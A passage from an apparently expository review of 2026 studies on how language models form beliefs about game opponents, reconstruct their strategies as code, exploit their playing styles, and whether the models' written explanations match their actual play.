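The models also made poor use of the estimates. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent also chooses A and nothing otherwise, while action B always earns 3. A player who thinks the opponent will choose A 70% of the time should choose A, which earns 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points on average. Sobotka and colleagues did this sort of calculation with the probe's estimates and found that the best response would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Telling the model these estimates in the prompt affected its choices more than the internal information did, but didn't consistently increase its payoff.

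The 95% figure doesn't show that the models believed one thing and did another, because the researchers trained the probe with the correct answers, so it could learn to combine scattered clues that the model itself never combined. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as whatever a linear probe can read, and say that this need not match what philosophers mean by the word. Their other experiment is more convincing evidence of a gap between belief and action. When they altered a model's activity to represent a different belief about the opponent, its moves changed only slightly. Similar edits to OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves as expected, so information about the board seems to guide that network much more directly.

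Models can also learn a game's rules without using them well. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. In another, Haunted Inn, a model learned which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. Someone who asked this model only about the rules would have overestimated how well it could play.

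### Reconstructing an opponent

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked language models to re-create an opponent. Thórisson and colleagues would count success at this as strong evidence of understanding the opponent. The targets were 75 programs that language models had written for five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food. A model watched a target play 20 games, compared the target's moves with those of its own reconstruction, and revised the code. It could also write up to five opponents to test how the target responded to particular situations. After five rounds, the researchers compared the reconstruction's moves with the target's in new games.

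The best of the 12 models, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target, and the weakest closed 34%. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 inferred that the target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and chose vertical moves when two routes were equally short. This account of the opponent can be tested by checking whether the reconstruction makes the same moves. But different programs can behave almost identically, so a close match doesn't prove that the model has found the target's actual rules.

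Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether such knowledge helps a model win. Five models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets and revised the programs over five rounds. In the first of three conditions, the models had only the rules of the game and the results of their earlier rounds. In the second, they also had a reconstruction of the target's code, and in the third, they had the code itself.

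On average, all five models won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the real code. Weaker models benefited most. GPT-5 gained a lot in the first round, but the advantage shrank as it learned from its results. Overall, it did nearly as well without any information about the target, apparently because its knowledge of the games and of how to write programs for them was enough.

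Some of the pattern among weaker models comes from the way the researchers calculated the benefit. They subtracted the win rate without information from the win rate with it, so a model that was unlucky without information would seem to benefit more from having it. They also chose the 20 targets with the most accurate reconstructions, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less. And the targets never changed their play, whereas a real opponent might notice it was losing and adapt.

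In this experiment, the models learned about the opponent from a document that the researchers could give or withhold. This avoided the usual problem of having to infer from wins alone which kind of knowledge produced them. The researchers also told the models to write sound programs first and then use the opponent's code to refine them, since a fragile exploit might fail if the opponent differed slightly. Running each finished program against the others in the collection would show whether the model had followed this advice.

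### Winning with the wrong belief

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, had a language model exploit opponents' recognisable habits without training the model. Before each move, their system uses the opponent's past actions to calculate how likely the opponent is to have each of six styles. It gives the model these probabilities, along with what an equilibrium strategy would do. It may also suggest possibilities that the model overlooked in similar earlier games. The model then decides whether to depart from equilibrium play.

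The clearest gains came in Goofspiel. Each player has cards numbered 1 to 5 and uses them to bid for prizes worth 1 to 5 points, which appear in random order. An opponent called Mirror always bids the card that matches the prize. A player who spots this can bid one higher for the prizes worth 1 to 4 and use the 1 on the prize worth 5, winning by 10 points to 5. Against Mirror, SAGE won steadily, a program playing an equilibrium strategy gained only modestly, and the same language model without SAGE lost. Removing the information about the opponent's style lowered SAGE's average result across all six styles in Goofspiel by almost a point a game.

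SAGE could also win when it misidentified its opponent's playing style. In Leduc poker, it usually misclassified a "maniac", who bets wildly, as a loose-aggressive player, who also plays too many hands and bets too often. It still won a lot because the same counter-strategy works against both. But in Liar's Dice, it misclassified a cautious player as a random one and scored lower as a result.

So a model can be wrong about an opponent's style and still know enough to exploit it. Maniacs and loose-aggressive players could be beaten in much the same way, but beating a cautious player took a different strategy from beating a random one. Testing only whether SAGE identified the opponent's style would have counted both cases as errors. It would be better to test whether SAGE can predict what the opponent is likely to do next, since exploiting the opponent depends on that.

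These wins are limited evidence that the language model understood its opponents, because another part of the system estimated their styles. Being good at exploitation also didn't make SAGE robust. At Leduc poker, it lost almost three chips a game to the same kind of language model that received only the equilibrium advice. SAGE classified this opponent as a maniac too, but won just 8% of their 60 games.

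### Comparing explanations with play

A model may state a sound principle and still play badly. Yuan and colleagues quote their self-play tic-tac-toe model as writing that the player who moves second should concentrate on blocking the opponent's lines, and they take this as a sign that it understands its role. The advice is good, and training raised the model's average score when moving second against the 100-simulation search from −0.63 to −0.36. But it still lost more games than it won, although correct blocking and a few other precautions are enough to draw every time. The model's explanation shows that it knew what to aim for, but it often failed to do it.

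An explanation can also be convincing when there is little evidence for it. Chen and colleagues describe a hand of Leduc poker in which the model held a jack and the public card was a king. An equilibrium strategy would check 99.3% of the time. The model bet instead, and its stated reason was that the opponent was a very tight player who often folded. It won the hand, which made the explanation look better supported than it was. The system's probability for that style was only 17.6%, barely more than the 16.7% it would be if all six styles were equally likely. The name of the run's file suggests that the opponent was a tight-aggressive player, the system's second choice at 17.3%.

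The same study found that such reasoning can be unstable. When the model reasoned freely about Leduc poker, more than 47% of its planning steps relied on assumptions that it later reversed. When it considered the same situation several times, its estimate of how likely the opponent was to make a particular move ranged from 10% to 90%. Any one of these accounts might have sounded plausible, so a researcher should ask for an explanation several times before treating it as a description of how the model chooses its moves.

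Inaccurate explanations can make later play worse if the model relies on them. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system that turns experience into written advice produced advice to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier games led to better results overall than the methods that summarised it. But written lessons aren't always harmful. With Claude Opus 5, one of the summarising methods did better than keeping the full record.

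Explanations are most useful when they predict what the model will do in a new situation. If a model says it bluffed because its opponent folds too often, a researcher can have it play several hands against someone who never folds. If it keeps bluffing, the stated reason probably didn't produce the original bet. Stopping would support the explanation, because one that was merely plausible could easily have failed this test. The model should also keep bluffing against a player who folds too often when the researcher changes something the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the player's name.

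A player that can't explain its moves may still understand the game. In Sobotka and colleagues' study, probes found information inside the models that the models could not report accurately, even though they could answer in words. If a network produces only moves, researchers can still test it against the same new opponent and see whether it stops bluffing.
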